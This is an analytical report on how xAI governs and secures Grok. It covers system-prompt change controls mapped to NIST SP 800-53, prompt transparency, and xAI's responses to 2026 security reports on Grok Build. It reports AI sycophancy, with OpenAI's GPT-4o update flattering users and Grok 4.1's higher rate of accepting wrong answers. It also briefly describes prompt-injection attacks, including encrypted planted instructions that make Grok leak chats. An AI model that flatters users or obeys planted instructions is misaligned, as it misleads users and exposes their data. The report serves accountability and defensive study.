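A harmful prompt edit can reach the public as quickly as xAI's repairs to Grok 4 did, so safeguards have to act before Grok starts using the edit. Most of the useful safeguards are well established, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes them in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, mainly under configuration management (CM).

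NIST wrote the catalogue for federal agencies, and private companies can mostly choose how much of it to follow. Companies that sell cloud services to the government have less choice because of FedRAMP, the government's approval program for those services. Cloudaware, a cloud-management software vendor, lists CM-5, the control on who may change a system, in both the low and high sets of FedRAMP requirements.

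### From an edit to the live service

Suppose an engineer wants @grok to keep its replies under 100 words. She adds that instruction on a branch, a separate working version of the files. Administrators can protect the main branch, which holds the official prompt, so that the repository software rejects any change that doesn't meet certain conditions, such as approval by a second person.

CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces NIST's main control on changes. It requires an organization to decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change, approve or reject it, and keep a record. The first step is easy to overlook. If xAI's list of controlled changes covered only edits to the prompt, it would not have included the July code update.

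NIST also has a stricter measure, dual authorization, which blocks a change unless two qualified people carry it out. It seems to be optional even for very sensitive systems. Open Security Architecture, a site that republishes the NIST catalogue, shows no baseline for dual authorization. By contrast, it places automated enforcement of access rules in NIST's "high" baseline, the default controls for the most sensitive federal systems. The same page mentions change windows, which allow changes only at specified times. A window limited to office hours would have blocked an edit at 3:15 AM, or at least made it stand out.

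An engineer who can edit the live prompt by hand can bypass approval, so companies separate permission to write a change from permission to deploy it. Deployment software copies the approved text from the main branch to the live service, where ordinary engineers have no permission to change it. NIST covers this under its limits on privileges in production, meaning the systems that customers use.

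Before release, automated tests run the new prompt on a fixed set of questions and check the answers. This precaution is fairly ordinary, and Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Configuration Management (CM)* (2025) lists testing changes and analyzing their security impact among the university's 12 controls. For Grok, the tests need to cover the upstream code as well as the official prompt, or they will miss a fault like the one in July.

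They also need the right questions. If a fault affects a share *p* of replies, a random sample of *n* replies misses it with this probability:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The frequencies assumed here for the three incidents are invented. If the May edit spoiled half of all replies, a sample of 20 replies would miss it about once in a million tries. If the July update produced one hateful reply in 100, a sample of 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. But if only one question in 10,000 concerned Musk, Trump and misinformation, a sample of 300 would miss the February edit 97% of the time, so catching it would require deliberately testing how Grok treats its owner.

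The next step is to give the new version to a small share of users. If @grok posted 10,000 replies an hour, the public would see 100 replies from the new version in a one-hour trial on 1% of traffic, compared with 160,000 over 16 hours at full scale. A trial that small would have about a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one reply in 100, so a cautious company would run the trial for longer or first test the new version on deliberately hostile threads.

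Monitoring continues after full release. For @grok, software could count how often replies introduce a subject absent from the thread and alert a person when the number jumps. That person needs an easy way to restore the previous prompt. NIST's catalogue includes keeping earlier configurations for this purpose, though its monitoring controls mainly concern attacks and unauthorized use, not offensive replies.

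The system should also log the exact text of each change, the account that made it and any approvals. People who can edit the prompt shouldn't be able to edit the log. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a copy of NIST's text, states that records of changes allow an organization to act afterwards if it discovers an unauthorized change.

A company needs a way to act without prior approval in an emergency, because waiting for an approver at night can do more harm than acting alone. A sensible procedure lets one person switch the account off or restore an earlier approved prompt, but not write new instructions. It alerts several colleagues immediately and requires a second person to review the action the next day. Under this procedure, nobody could have used emergency access to add a political response in May.

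### The three incidents, control by control

In the table, each control is assessed against xAI's own accounts of the incidents. Some entries depend on facts xAI never published, such as how someone bypassed review in May.

| Control and nearest NIST reference | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected main branch (CM-5) | Prevents a lone edit | Prevents it only if the edit went through that branch | No effect |
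| Second approver (CM-3, CM-5(4)) | Prevents it, unless the reviewer misses the line | No effect if somebody can bypass review | Little effect if the old lines are out of view |
| No manual edits to the live copy (CM-5(5)) | Prevents it, if that was the route | Probably prevents it | No effect |
| Behavior tests (CM-3(2), CM-4) | Detect it only with questions about Musk or Trump | Prevent it, if no change can skip them | Prevent it, with hostile threads and the full code |
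| Trial on a small share of traffic (CM-3(2), loosely) | Affects fewer users, but may not reveal the fault | Reveals it within minutes | Probably reveals it within hours |
| Monitoring of replies (SI-4, loosely) | Little effect | Shortens it by hours | Shortens it by hours |
| Quick rollback (CM-2(3)) | Little effect, since xAI reversed it quickly | Shortens it once somebody notices | Shortens it, without a search for the cause |
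| Tamper-resistant logs (CM-5(1), AU-9) | Show how the line went live | Show which account made the edit, and how | Show the extra lines, if they record the full input |
| Emergency route with later review (CM-3) | No effect | Exposes the edit within a day, if somebody misused emergency access | No effect |

Access controls would have been most useful in May but would have done almost nothing in July, when the fault probably came through an ordinary release. In February, review by a second person would probably have been the best protection. Automated tests could easily have missed the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, but almost anyone who read it would have seen the problem.

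The programmer Ian Bicking objected to relying on any of these controls. He called it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update for the July posts, arguing that a small edit cannot push other companies' models into Nazism (quoted in Willison, 2025). The quoted passage includes no test results, and Bicking was probably too confident about other models. But a model that reliably refused to praise Hitler would have limited the damage from the July update even if every control in the table had failed.

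### An approved update that passed its tests

OpenAI had a comparable failure a few weeks before the "white genocide" episode, though nobody had broken a rule. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

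OpenAI had changed the model's training, not its system prompt, by combining several modifications that each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI initially assessed that the new reward signals together had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran most of the checks described above. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it on the basis of the favorable results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

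The trial on a small share of traffic may even have made the decision worse, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and users tend to like flattery. A staged release can reveal only the faults that someone is measuring. The same trial would probably have caught the May edit at xAI, because few users who asked about baseball would have liked an answer that discussed South Africa.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's excessive praise, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was a reasonable emergency measure, but it changed a live system with little time for testing. xAI's July update was live for only 16 hours, but its effects were far more obvious than excessive praise.

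OpenAI's review explains its decision better than either of xAI's. In it, OpenAI describes the evidence for and against release, admits that it overruled the testers, and says which rules it changed. Problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability can now block a release even when the metrics are good. OpenAI also promised to announce small updates and consider an extra round of testing with volunteers. xAI never explained who approved the July update or what the tests had shown. It did publish the instructions it blamed and the wording of its later repairs, while OpenAI's review does not include the text of its emergency prompt.

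xAI has since tested for sycophancy, with a result that raises a different problem. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a document about the model's testing, the company reports how often Grok accepts a wrong answer that the user suggests, such as that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. The rate was 7% for Grok 4, but 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. The card says that training reduced sycophancy, which may be true compared with an earlier stage of Grok 4.1, but the released model was still worse than its predecessor on this test. xAI released it anyway. The company may have had good reasons, but the card gives no limit above which the result would have stopped the release.

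The card also discloses that xAI found and corrected an error in the settings of its earlier refusal tests. The tests were supposed to cover several languages but had used only the English prompts. The same kind of mistake could easily leave a piece of upstream code out of a test without anyone noticing.

### When the owner orders the change

A second approver offers much less protection if Musk orders the edit, because the approver works for him and may risk their job by refusing. The wording of NIST's control does not help much either. Under an older version on STIG Viewer, a site that reproduces government security requirements, the two people should judge whether changes are "correct implementations of approved changes". If Musk has already approved the aim, the second person only needs to check that the new line achieves it.

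The review that CM-3 requires also focuses mainly on how each change affects security and privacy. An instruction to ignore critics of xAI's owner does not leak data or give an intruder access, so a company could follow the control carefully and still approve the instruction.

The July change may be an example. PolitiFact reported that Musk had spent weeks promising to overhaul Grok before xAI published the prompt lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims. xAI has never called those lines unauthorized. Nobody has shown that Musk wrote or ordered them, but they plainly fit what he had publicly asked for.

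Review is still useful in such a case. A second engineer might notice that an instruction to mention South Africa will affect replies about unrelated topics such as pigs, and a formal request would leave a record and a witness. But protection against the owner's wishes has to come from someone he can't easily dismiss, such as a board committee or an outside auditor, and from rules that the company adopts in advance. One such rule could require the prompt to treat Musk like any other public figure. In July 2025, xAI added a line with a similar aim, telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs, but that line is an instruction to the model, and anyone who controls the prompt can delete it.

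One can also reasonably argue that Musk may decide what views his product expresses, as a newspaper's owner may. On that view, the problem is concealment, because users who ask Grok about misinformation can't allow for its bias if they don't know about the instruction. Publishing every change quickly would address this better than requiring a second approver.

### xAI's promises after May

Mandatory review is the hardest of xAI's three promises to assess because the company gave no technical details of it in May or in its July explanation. The July code update shows that the promise was too narrow, though not that xAI broke it. To control Grok's input, xAI needs to review every piece of software that can add text to it.

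Some of the repair work after July was risky. According to Engadget, xAI said it had "refactored the entire system", meaning it had reorganized the code. @grok's public replies resumed a little over three days after the shutdown, which is very little time to rebuild a system, review the changes and test them on a realistic range of threads. The company may have used "entire" loosely, or begun the work earlier.

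The July incident was the most direct test of xAI's promise of round-the-clock monitoring, and the result was poor. The May edit was live for perhaps half a day, but xAI did not yet have a monitoring team. The July update was live for 16 hours, nearly eight weeks after xAI said it was setting one up. Finding the old instructions may have taken time, but xAI could have switched off the account without finding them.

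xAI's first public response suggests that the warning came from outside. On 8 July it said it had acted "since being made aware of the content", in a statement that Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* (2025) reproduced. The company could have been describing an alert from its own staff, but people don't usually describe their own discovery that way. It also said that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. Engadget pointed out that neither X nor xAI had explained whether they had tried to do this earlier. A filter that checks replies before publication should work better than a team that reads them afterwards, provided that it recognizes phrases such as "every damn time" as antisemitic.

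There has been little evidence since then. A week after the outburst, xAI said it was "actively monitoring" Grok 4 for further problems. In the Grok 4.1 card from November, the company said it would continue to explore real-time safety monitoring, but for people using Grok as an agent for tasks such as fraud, not for replies on X. The card does show one clear improvement, which is that xAI tested the model with its production system prompt. The listed tests cover dangerous requests, lying, sycophancy and several hazardous skills, but none measures political slant or hateful replies in ordinary conversation, the faults that had embarrassed the company that year.

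### The public record of Grok's prompts

xAI kept its third promise quickly, by putting Grok's prompts in a public GitHub repository called grok-prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found prompts there for Grok 4 on the web and on X, for Grok 3, for the @grok bot, and for a feature that explains posts. The repository also contained short texts that xAI adds before the instructions of developers who use Grok through its API.

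Of the eight companies that the institute compared, only xAI and Anthropic disclosed the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, but these do not apply to its API, and Willison found that they left out descriptions of the model's tools. xAI was unusually open in also publishing its API prefixes.

Within two months, the repository allowed journalists to quote the new instructions about the media before xAI had explained anything. Quiroz-Gutierrez published his article about them at 7:53 AM Pacific time on 8 July, more than seven hours before the company disabled @grok. The later repairs were public too. Because the repository keeps old versions, the New York Times could run the same political questions with prompts from different dates.

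xAI has not kept it current. The company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed 18 November 2025 as the repository's last update when a copy of the page from September 2026 recorded it. That was the day after the date on the Grok 4.1 card. On the same page, three of the company's other repositories had updates from 10 September 2026, so nearly ten months had passed for grok-prompts while xAI was still actively publishing other code.

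An earlier, shorter gap lasted at least seven weeks. As of 24 October 2025, xAI's page gave 2 September as the date of the latest update. The prompts may not have changed in that period. That explanation is much less plausible for the later gap, because xAI's news page lists Grok 4.6 on several outside services in August 2026. A company could run a new model with its old instructions, but every published prompt is unlikely to have stayed the same through most of a year of new releases. The institute's judgment that xAI "regularly" releases its full prompts was reasonable in November 2025 but is now out of date.

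xAI had also invited the public to comment on every change. Between the two copies of its GitHub page, the number of open reports rose from 46 to 66, and proposed edits awaiting a decision rose from 25 to 27. Many of them may be jokes or spam, and some of the authors may have had replies. But the inactivity since November means that readers have had no new prompt changes to review there.

The repository was incomplete even while xAI was updating it. Its published history lacked at least one of the old instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had revealed the instructions for several characters, including a romantic anime girl, a therapist, and a conspiracy theorist meant to persuade users that a secret global cabal runs the world. The Future of Life Institute's list of the repository's contents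 does not mention these persona prompts. The repository may have contained them without the institute listing them separately, but the public learned of them through a fault in the website.

Another apparent omission is probably less serious. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version that works longer on each question, refused to reveal its prompt. This seemed to contradict a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin said "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". Willison first treated the refusal as deliberate, then added that it might be a display error. He also warned that a prompt the model did produce might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

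Willison suggested that xAI stop updating the published prompt files by hand and have its software publish each new version when the company deploys it. That would have prevented most delays and made a long gap between updates easier to interpret. It would not have revealed the July instructions unless the software also published everything that the upstream code added.

### Proving what Grok receives

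The live Grok service may use a different version of the system prompt from the one xAI publishes on GitHub, and outsiders have no reliable way to compare them. The published files are also mostly templates. Software fills in the gaps and includes or removes certain lines depending on set conditions, so two users could get noticeably different instructions from the same file.

Asking Grok to repeat its prompt revealed an edit in February. Not finding an edit this way is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because a hidden instruction might apply only to certain subjects or accounts.

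Digital signatures would provide a stronger check. When xAI approves a prompt, its release system could attach a signature that only an approved key can produce, and the servers would reject any prompt without a valid one. NIST has a separate control for signed components, CM-14. Signing would stop someone from quietly editing the live copy, unless that person could also sign prompts or turn off the check. It would have helped in July only if the signature requirement had covered the complete set of instructions after the upstream code had processed them.

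A tamper-resistant log could show what the servers actually used. The software would first calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the text changes. Each new entry in the log would include the fingerprint of the previous entry:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to recalculate every later fingerprint. If xAI published the latest fingerprint each day, outsiders could keep their own copies, and a rewritten history would no longer match them. The company could leave users' posts out of the log and record only its own instructions, along with the versions of the code and template that produced them. An auditor could rerun the code and check that it produced the same text.

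This still requires somebody to confirm that the servers write accurate entries. An outside auditor could choose live requests at random, inspect the full input inside xAI, and compare its instructions with the log and the public file. This would take time and give outsiders access to sensitive systems, but xAI would not have to publish its search methods or users' conversations. The European Union's code of practice for AI already calls for signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Regulators can compare that text with the public copy on GitHub, but somebody would still have to check the servers to confirm that either one matches the prompt in use.

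Even then, the prompt explains only part of Grok's behavior. Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer in The Decoder's April tests, and The Decoder suggested that xAI might be adjusting the probabilities of certain outputs or fine-tuning the model. The tests could not distinguish these interventions from ordinary changes in the model or its search results. To rule them out, an auditor would need the prompt, records of the model's training, and records of any later processing of its answers.

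## How xAI responded to outside security reports in 2026

Until auditors have that kind of access, xAI will probably keep learning about many faults from outsiders, as it did in 2025. How much harm a fault does then depends partly on how the company handles the report. The company needs a contact address that somebody reads and people to triage reports, which means checking whether a report is right, how serious the problem is and who should fix it. The next step is containment, or stopping the harm before a permanent fix is ready. The company should also tell the people affected, so that they can protect themselves, and publish an account of what went wrong.

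Two outside security reports in 2026 were about Grok Build, which is the name of both a command-line tool for programmers and a web service that turns a written description into a working app. The July report covered the command-line tool, and the November report covered apps built with the web service.

### The reporting channel before Grok Build

xAI had a way to receive reports by 2024, but researchers didn't always get much from it. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes one who told the company about several ways to manipulate Grok with text planted where it would read it. The researcher answered xAI's questions for weeks, after which the company closed every report as "Informational", a label for reports that need no fix. By April 2025 xAI was sending people to its bug bounty on HackerOne, as GitGuardian found.

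In June 2026, researchers told xAI about an attack that used encrypted instructions to make Grok leak users' chats. The attack still worked on 20 August, at least seven weeks after the warning, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). No AI company has a complete fix for this type of attack, so the delay doesn't by itself show that xAI neglected the report.

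### July: the tool that uploaded whole repositories

On Saturday 11 July 2026, an independent researcher known as cereblab published *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, an analysis of version 0.2.93 of the command-line tool. cereblab (2026) describes routing the tool's traffic through a proxy, a program that records everything passing between a computer and the internet. The test files contained unique marker strings, so any file that left the machine would be easy to recognize in the recording.

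One was a .env file with a fake API key and a fake database password. When Grok read the file, both went to xAI unaltered, once in the request to the model and again in an archive bound for a Google Cloud storage bucket that xAI controlled. Storing a copy of the password is harder to justify than sending it to the model, because any cloud coding tool has to send the model the files it works on.

In the more important test, cereblab planted a file in a real repository, then told Grok to reply "OK" and not to read any files. The tool still uploaded the entire repository, packed into a single file of about 152 KB. cereblab unpacked the recorded copy and found the planted file with its marker intact, along with the full commit history. The test gave the same result on a second, unrelated repository.

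To test whether the upload had a size limit, cereblab filled a repository with about 12 GB of random data. The model received about 192 KB during that session, while 5.10 GiB went to storage before cereblab stopped recording. The press widely repeated the ratio between these figures, about 27,800 to 1. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* presented it as the excess over what the coding task needed. But the ratio depends mostly on how much random data cereblab added and would have been far smaller for a small project, so the planted file is better evidence of the fault.

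cereblab was careful about the limits of the work. The tests did not show that xAI trained models on the code, and they did not cover files on a repository's ignore list, where careful programmers put their .env files. The fake secrets also did not look like real keys, so a filter for real ones could have existed.

Others soon confirmed the main finding. The security company Cantina reverse-engineered the program and also found that it uploaded more than any task required (*Every agent will have a grok build moment*). One user's logs showed 339 queued uploads from four repositories, and in one session the "repository" was the user's whole home directory. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in cereblab's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex uploaded no such bundle. Google's Gemini tool didn't either, but it reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task.

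### xAI's response in July

Musk first replied publicly that "your privacy settings are always respected", as quoted in The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*. cereblab's results contradict this, at least as most users would understand it, because the tool had uploaded the repository even with the "Improve the model" setting turned off. xAI then added a privacy command to the tool, but cereblab tested the command and found that it controlled how long xAI kept the data, not whether the tool sent it.

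xAI handled containment much better. On 13 July the same version of the program stopped uploading, and cereblab recorded no uploads to storage in six retests. xAI had switched the function off from its own servers, so users were protected without installing anything. Cereblab seems to have published without first reporting the problem privately, so two days over a weekend is a quick response.

Musk also promised that all the data users had uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted". By 15 July xAI had published the tool's source code under a license that lets anyone reuse it. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison (2026) had still seen no official explanation of why the tool uploaded so much. Cantina nevertheless praised the company's openness and said its response had set a standard for the industry.

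It helps that programmers can now read the Grok Build code on their own computers, but the code does not show who at xAI could open the storage bucket, how long it had been filling, or whether anyone emptied it. On 14 July cereblab noted that nobody had confirmed the deletion was complete. According to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*, parts of the upload function remained in the published code, though disabled. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, warned that xAI could turn uploads back on by changing a setting on its servers. Users who commented on cereblab's page found a setting on their own machines that blocked whole-repository uploads regardless of the server setting.

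### Other companies' keys in xAI's storage

The July uploads gave xAI copies of its customers' keys to databases, cloud accounts and servers, whereas in 2025 strangers had copies of keys that xAI had issued. The number of customer keys uploaded is unknown but could be large. Grok 4.5 had just come out, and many developers were trying it through the command-line tool, according to Gergely in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. One developer, quoted by Willison, ran the tool in a home directory and reported that it uploaded SSH keys, which log a user in to remote computers, and a password manager's database. The database would normally be encrypted, but the SSH keys might not be.

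The problem was worse because the upload included the commit history, which contained every earlier version of the files. If Dana, the invented developer, had never revoked the key in her first commit, xAI would have received a working copy of it.

Deleting the stored files would not fully solve this, since someone with access to the bucket could already have copied a key. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) therefore said that affected developers might need to replace their credentials. Hyrax advised any team that had used the tool in a repository before 13 July to treat the keys there as exposed. There is no public evidence that anyone misused them, but customers cannot inspect xAI's access records, and replacing a key usually takes an hour or two.

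xAI could have made that work easier by telling each user which repositories it had stored. People signed in to the tool with an account, and the uploads carried a record of each file's name, so the company probably had the necessary information. It does not seem to have sent such notices.

### November: apps at addresses that anyone could list

The second report came from Claroc, a company that looks for security problems in AI-built software. When someone publishes an app with Grok Build's web service, the app gets an address made of a few random words followed by "grok.me". Engadget reported that the words provide up to 38 bits of randomness, or about 275 billion combinations. Claroc found 43,601 addresses in use, so a person guessing at random would need this many attempts to find one:

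2³⁸ ÷ 43,601 ≈ 6.3 million

However, people could find the sites without guessing their addresses. Before opening a site, a browser looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS) to find the right machine. Some companies collect the names people look up and sell access to searchable databases of them, a practice known as passive DNS. Grok Build put its random words in the site's name, so a search for everything ending in "grok.me" returned a list of the sites. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* explains that Google puts the random part of its sharing links after the site's name, where DNS never records it.

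Press accounts of Claroc's counts differ slightly, and some attach the percentages to the wrong totals:

| Count | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses found | 43,601 | |
| Addresses examined | 43,551 | |
| Live apps | 37,571 | 86.3% of addresses examined |
| Apps open without signing in | 35,578 | 94.7% of live apps |
| Open apps with internal or personal data | about 3,600 | about 10% of open apps |
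| Open apps with a high or critical exposure | about 700 | about 2% of open apps |

The number of apps examined comes from Cybernews' *Grok doxxes thousands of apps*. The last two numbers are calculated from Claroc's rounded percentages. *Grok Build открыл без пароля 35 578 приложений* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the number of apps with internal or personal data at 650 to 800, but that range fits the 2% group much better than the 10% group.

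The 94.7% figure is less alarming than it seems. It covers only published apps, and most of those were games, calculators and landing pages that their makers may have meant to be public. Passive DNS also records only names that people have looked up, so it probably overrepresents apps that their makers had shared.

Among the serious cases, one app showed an intensive-care patient's laboratory results, and another had 3,784 records of workers' medical examinations. A contractor's timesheet app included the passwords for 18 accounts in the code it sent to every visitor's browser. Employees of xAI and X had made 24 of the open apps, including a sales map of 594 strategic accounts and an advertising proposal, marked confidential, to a US federal agency.

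### How quickly xAI answered Claroc

Claroc notified xAI on Sunday 8 November and again the next day. Webtekno's *Elon Musk'ın Yapay Zekâsı Kendi Şirketini de Yaktı* says xAI closed its 24 apps within hours of the first message. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount* says they were gone within two days. IBTimes UK, which relies on Ars Technica's reporting, says Claroc had received no direct reply when it published its findings on Tuesday. It also says the apps began to disappear after Ars Technica asked xAI for comment. Engadget says xAI did not respond until Claroc tagged Musk on X.

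xAI most likely took two days to act on Claroc's report. Webtekno's claim that it acted "within hours" conflicts with the accounts of Claroc and Ars Technica, which were both watching the apps, and may describe the time after the journalist's inquiry. The inquiry and Claroc's public post came too close together to tell which prompted xAI to act. A security report should be enough without either, but Claroc also gave the company very little time. It waited two days before publishing, one of them a Sunday, while researchers often wait weeks or months. It did withhold the apps' addresses.

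Punto Informatico's *Grok Build svela dati riservati (anche quelli di SpaceXSI)* reported on 12 November that the other users' apps remained open. The Russian report said the same a day later, when Claroc was itself contacting the affected organizations. No later report has described xAI closing those apps or warning their makers.

xAI had a reasonable argument against shutting down all 35,578, since that would have broken thousands of harmless websites. It could still have emailed every maker and asked whether the app was meant to be public. Meta went further in October, after Claroc found more than 6,800 links to shared conversations with its Muse assistant in the same kind of database. Meta suspended the sharing feature while it reviewed the findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links*. Its first response was no better than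 xAI's, however, because UA.News' *Claroc finds 6,800 links to Meta Muse chats* reported that Meta had not answered Claroc either.

### Bad design or careless users?

xAI's defense was that users had chosen to share. A representative of Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX bought in August, told Ars Technica that the apps were private by default and became public only when their makers decided to share them. (Cursor replied because its products were merging with xAI's, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor itself took the name Grok Build on 30 November.) xAI added that publishing took several steps, including accepting a legal notice, and that its employees' accounts were set to "Only you".

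Semana's *Expertos advierten comportamientos inusuales en Grok* reported that the Grok account on X also called the coverage "incorrect", saying it concerned the app builder on grok.com and not Grok Build. The chatbot may have generated this statement itself. The apps were still open, even if the coverage named the wrong product.

Claroc's tests show how both sides could be right about the default. An app stayed private until its maker pressed "Publish", but the next screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected. People could change that to "Invited users" or "Only you", but evidently few did. Claroc pointed out that all 35,578 open apps had gone through the publishing steps, so the steps did little to protect anyone who misunderstood them.

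The choice "Anyone with the link" was also misleading, because it suggests that a stranger needs to get the link from somebody. A salesperson who sent a proposal to one client could reasonably have thought that only the client would see it. If xAI's employees really did start with "Only you", the makers of the 24 apps must have changed the setting, which was a mistake for confidential documents. But the address system made anything shared with one client available to anyone who searched a database, and no user could have known that from the screen.

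xAI had had warnings about both parts of the problem. In August 2025 search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations that users had shared by link, as Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reported. In May 2026 Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) covered exposed apps from several rival services, some of which also replied that users had made them public. The Muse case then showed exactly how passive DNS could reveal links, less than three weeks before Claroc wrote to xAI. Claroc also acknowledged that Lovable, Bolt and Replit, three other app builders, had addresses that people could find in this way, though it said Grok's apps contained by far the most sensitive company data.

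Claroc proposed making private access the default, using addresses that are harder to discover, and warning makers whose app connects to a database without requiring a login. These changes would protect careless users as well as careful ones. Users are harder to blame for the July uploads, since the programmers made no mistake by running the tool in their own project folder.

### The four responses compared

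| | xAI employee's key (2025) | Elez's key (2025) | Repository uploads (July 2026) | Open apps (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it | GitGuardian, then Caturegli | GitGuardian | cereblab | Claroc |
| Main cause | Employee's mistake | Government staffer's mistake | Product design | Product design and users' choices |
| First warning to containment | About 60 days | At least 1 day, end unknown | About 2 days | About 2 days for xAI's apps, over 4 for others |
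| First known notice to xAI to containment | Less than a day | Unknown | About 2 days | Same as above |
| Public explanation | None | None known | Source code, but no reason for the uploads | A defense of the publishing steps |

Most of xAI's apparent large improvement in response time between 2025 and 2026 comes from counting from the first warning instead of the first message to the company. GitGuardian's original alert in March 2025 went only to the employee. Once GitGuardian wrote to xAI itself, the repository was gone within a day, a few hours after the company replied. The times also do not show that xAI became slower, because revoking one key is simpler than changing a product that thousands of people use.

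Publicity may have prompted xAI's quick action in 2026 more than the reporting channel did. xAI stopped the uploads after a public analysis spread among programmers, and removed its own apps after a post to Musk and a call from a journalist. The researchers who privately reported the encrypted-instruction attack in June were still waiting in August, though that attack was also the hardest of the three problems to fix.

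## What the incidents show about xAI's security

Philippe Caturegli, who publicized the first leaked key and examined the second, thought that two leaks were enough to judge the organization behind them. "One leak is a mistake," he told KrebsOnSecurity in July 2025, but repeated exposure of the same type of key showed "deeper negligence and a broken security culture". xAI issued both keys, so the charge is most interesting as a claim about xAI. It then needs four premises:

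1. The two leaks had a common cause at xAI.
2. Two leaks in a year are more than ordinary mistakes would produce at a company like xAI.
3. The cause was the attitude of xAI's staff and managers, not a missing tool or rule.
4. The same attitude affects other things xAI has to protect, such as model weights.

The first premise is partly right. An xAI employee published one key and a government staffer published the other, so careless coding inside xAI can't explain both. But xAI probably gave both keys a wide scope, and it left both active until outsiders found them. The third premise is hard to test from outside, because a company whose managers care about security can still lack a good tool for revoking keys.

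People who think the charge is unfair can dispute the second premise by arguing that leaks are common and that Musk's companies attract unusual attention. Musk's fame affected how many people heard about the leaked keys, but not whether they were found, because GitGuardian's scanner checks everyone's public code and flagged both. Attention matters more for the prompt changes, because @grok replies in public on a site full of Musk's admirers and critics. A similar edit to a chatbot that people use in private could last much longer before anyone noticed a pattern.

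### How common leaked keys are

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. That was 34% more than in 2024, and the largest annual increase since the company began publishing these counts in 2021. GitHub had nearly 22.8 million active public developers by the end of the year, so there were about 1.3 new secrets per developer, though hobby projects and a minority of very careless users presumably account for many. About 1.28 million of the secrets were for AI services, up 81%.

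Even a low rate of mistakes can produce several leaks at a large company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people hold xAI keys and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of publishing a working key in a given year. xAI would average one leak a year and would have two or more in about 26% of years. With 3,000 people and the same rate, it would have two or more in about 80% of years. A fast-growing company should therefore expect more leaks even if its employees become no more careless.

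Keys held by outsiders, such as Elez's, add to the risk. GitGuardian found that developers associated with 13 consulting firms had leaked 1,834 secrets it classed as critical or highly sensitive. Such firms hold credentials for many clients, who may have little idea where their keys are.

The closest comparison for xAI is Wiz's *Exposure Report*, which found verified leaks at 65% of the companies it covered. These were the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, except for a few with no presence on GitHub. SecureWorld covered the results in *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (12 November 2025).

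Wiz searched much more thoroughly than an ordinary scanner does, covering full commit histories, deleted forks, the logs of automated jobs, and gists (short pieces of code shared on GitHub). It also identified people who probably worked for or with each company and searched their personal repositories. Its study would therefore count the first xAI leak as the company's, while a study limited to official repositories might not.

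The 65% figure is still an imperfect basis for judging xAI. Wiz counted each company once, however many secrets it had leaked, and a secret did not have to be as valuable as a key to private models to count. Wiz also searched years of code, so 65% is not an annual rate. It named only a few of the companies, so xAI could be among those it counted.

Wiz and GitGuardian both sell products that detect leaked secrets, so both benefit when the problem looks large. Wiz counted only secrets it had verified, which limited how much it could exaggerate. If the figures are still too high, leaks are less common than they appear, and xAI's two leaks are somewhat stronger evidence against its security.

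### Exposures at other developers

Several of the leaks Wiz describes were at least as serious as xAI's. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, leaked several keys, including some that could be used to manage its whole account on a monitoring service. ElevenLabs, which generates synthetic speech, left a key to its own top-tier service in a configuration file. Both companies fixed the leaks promptly.

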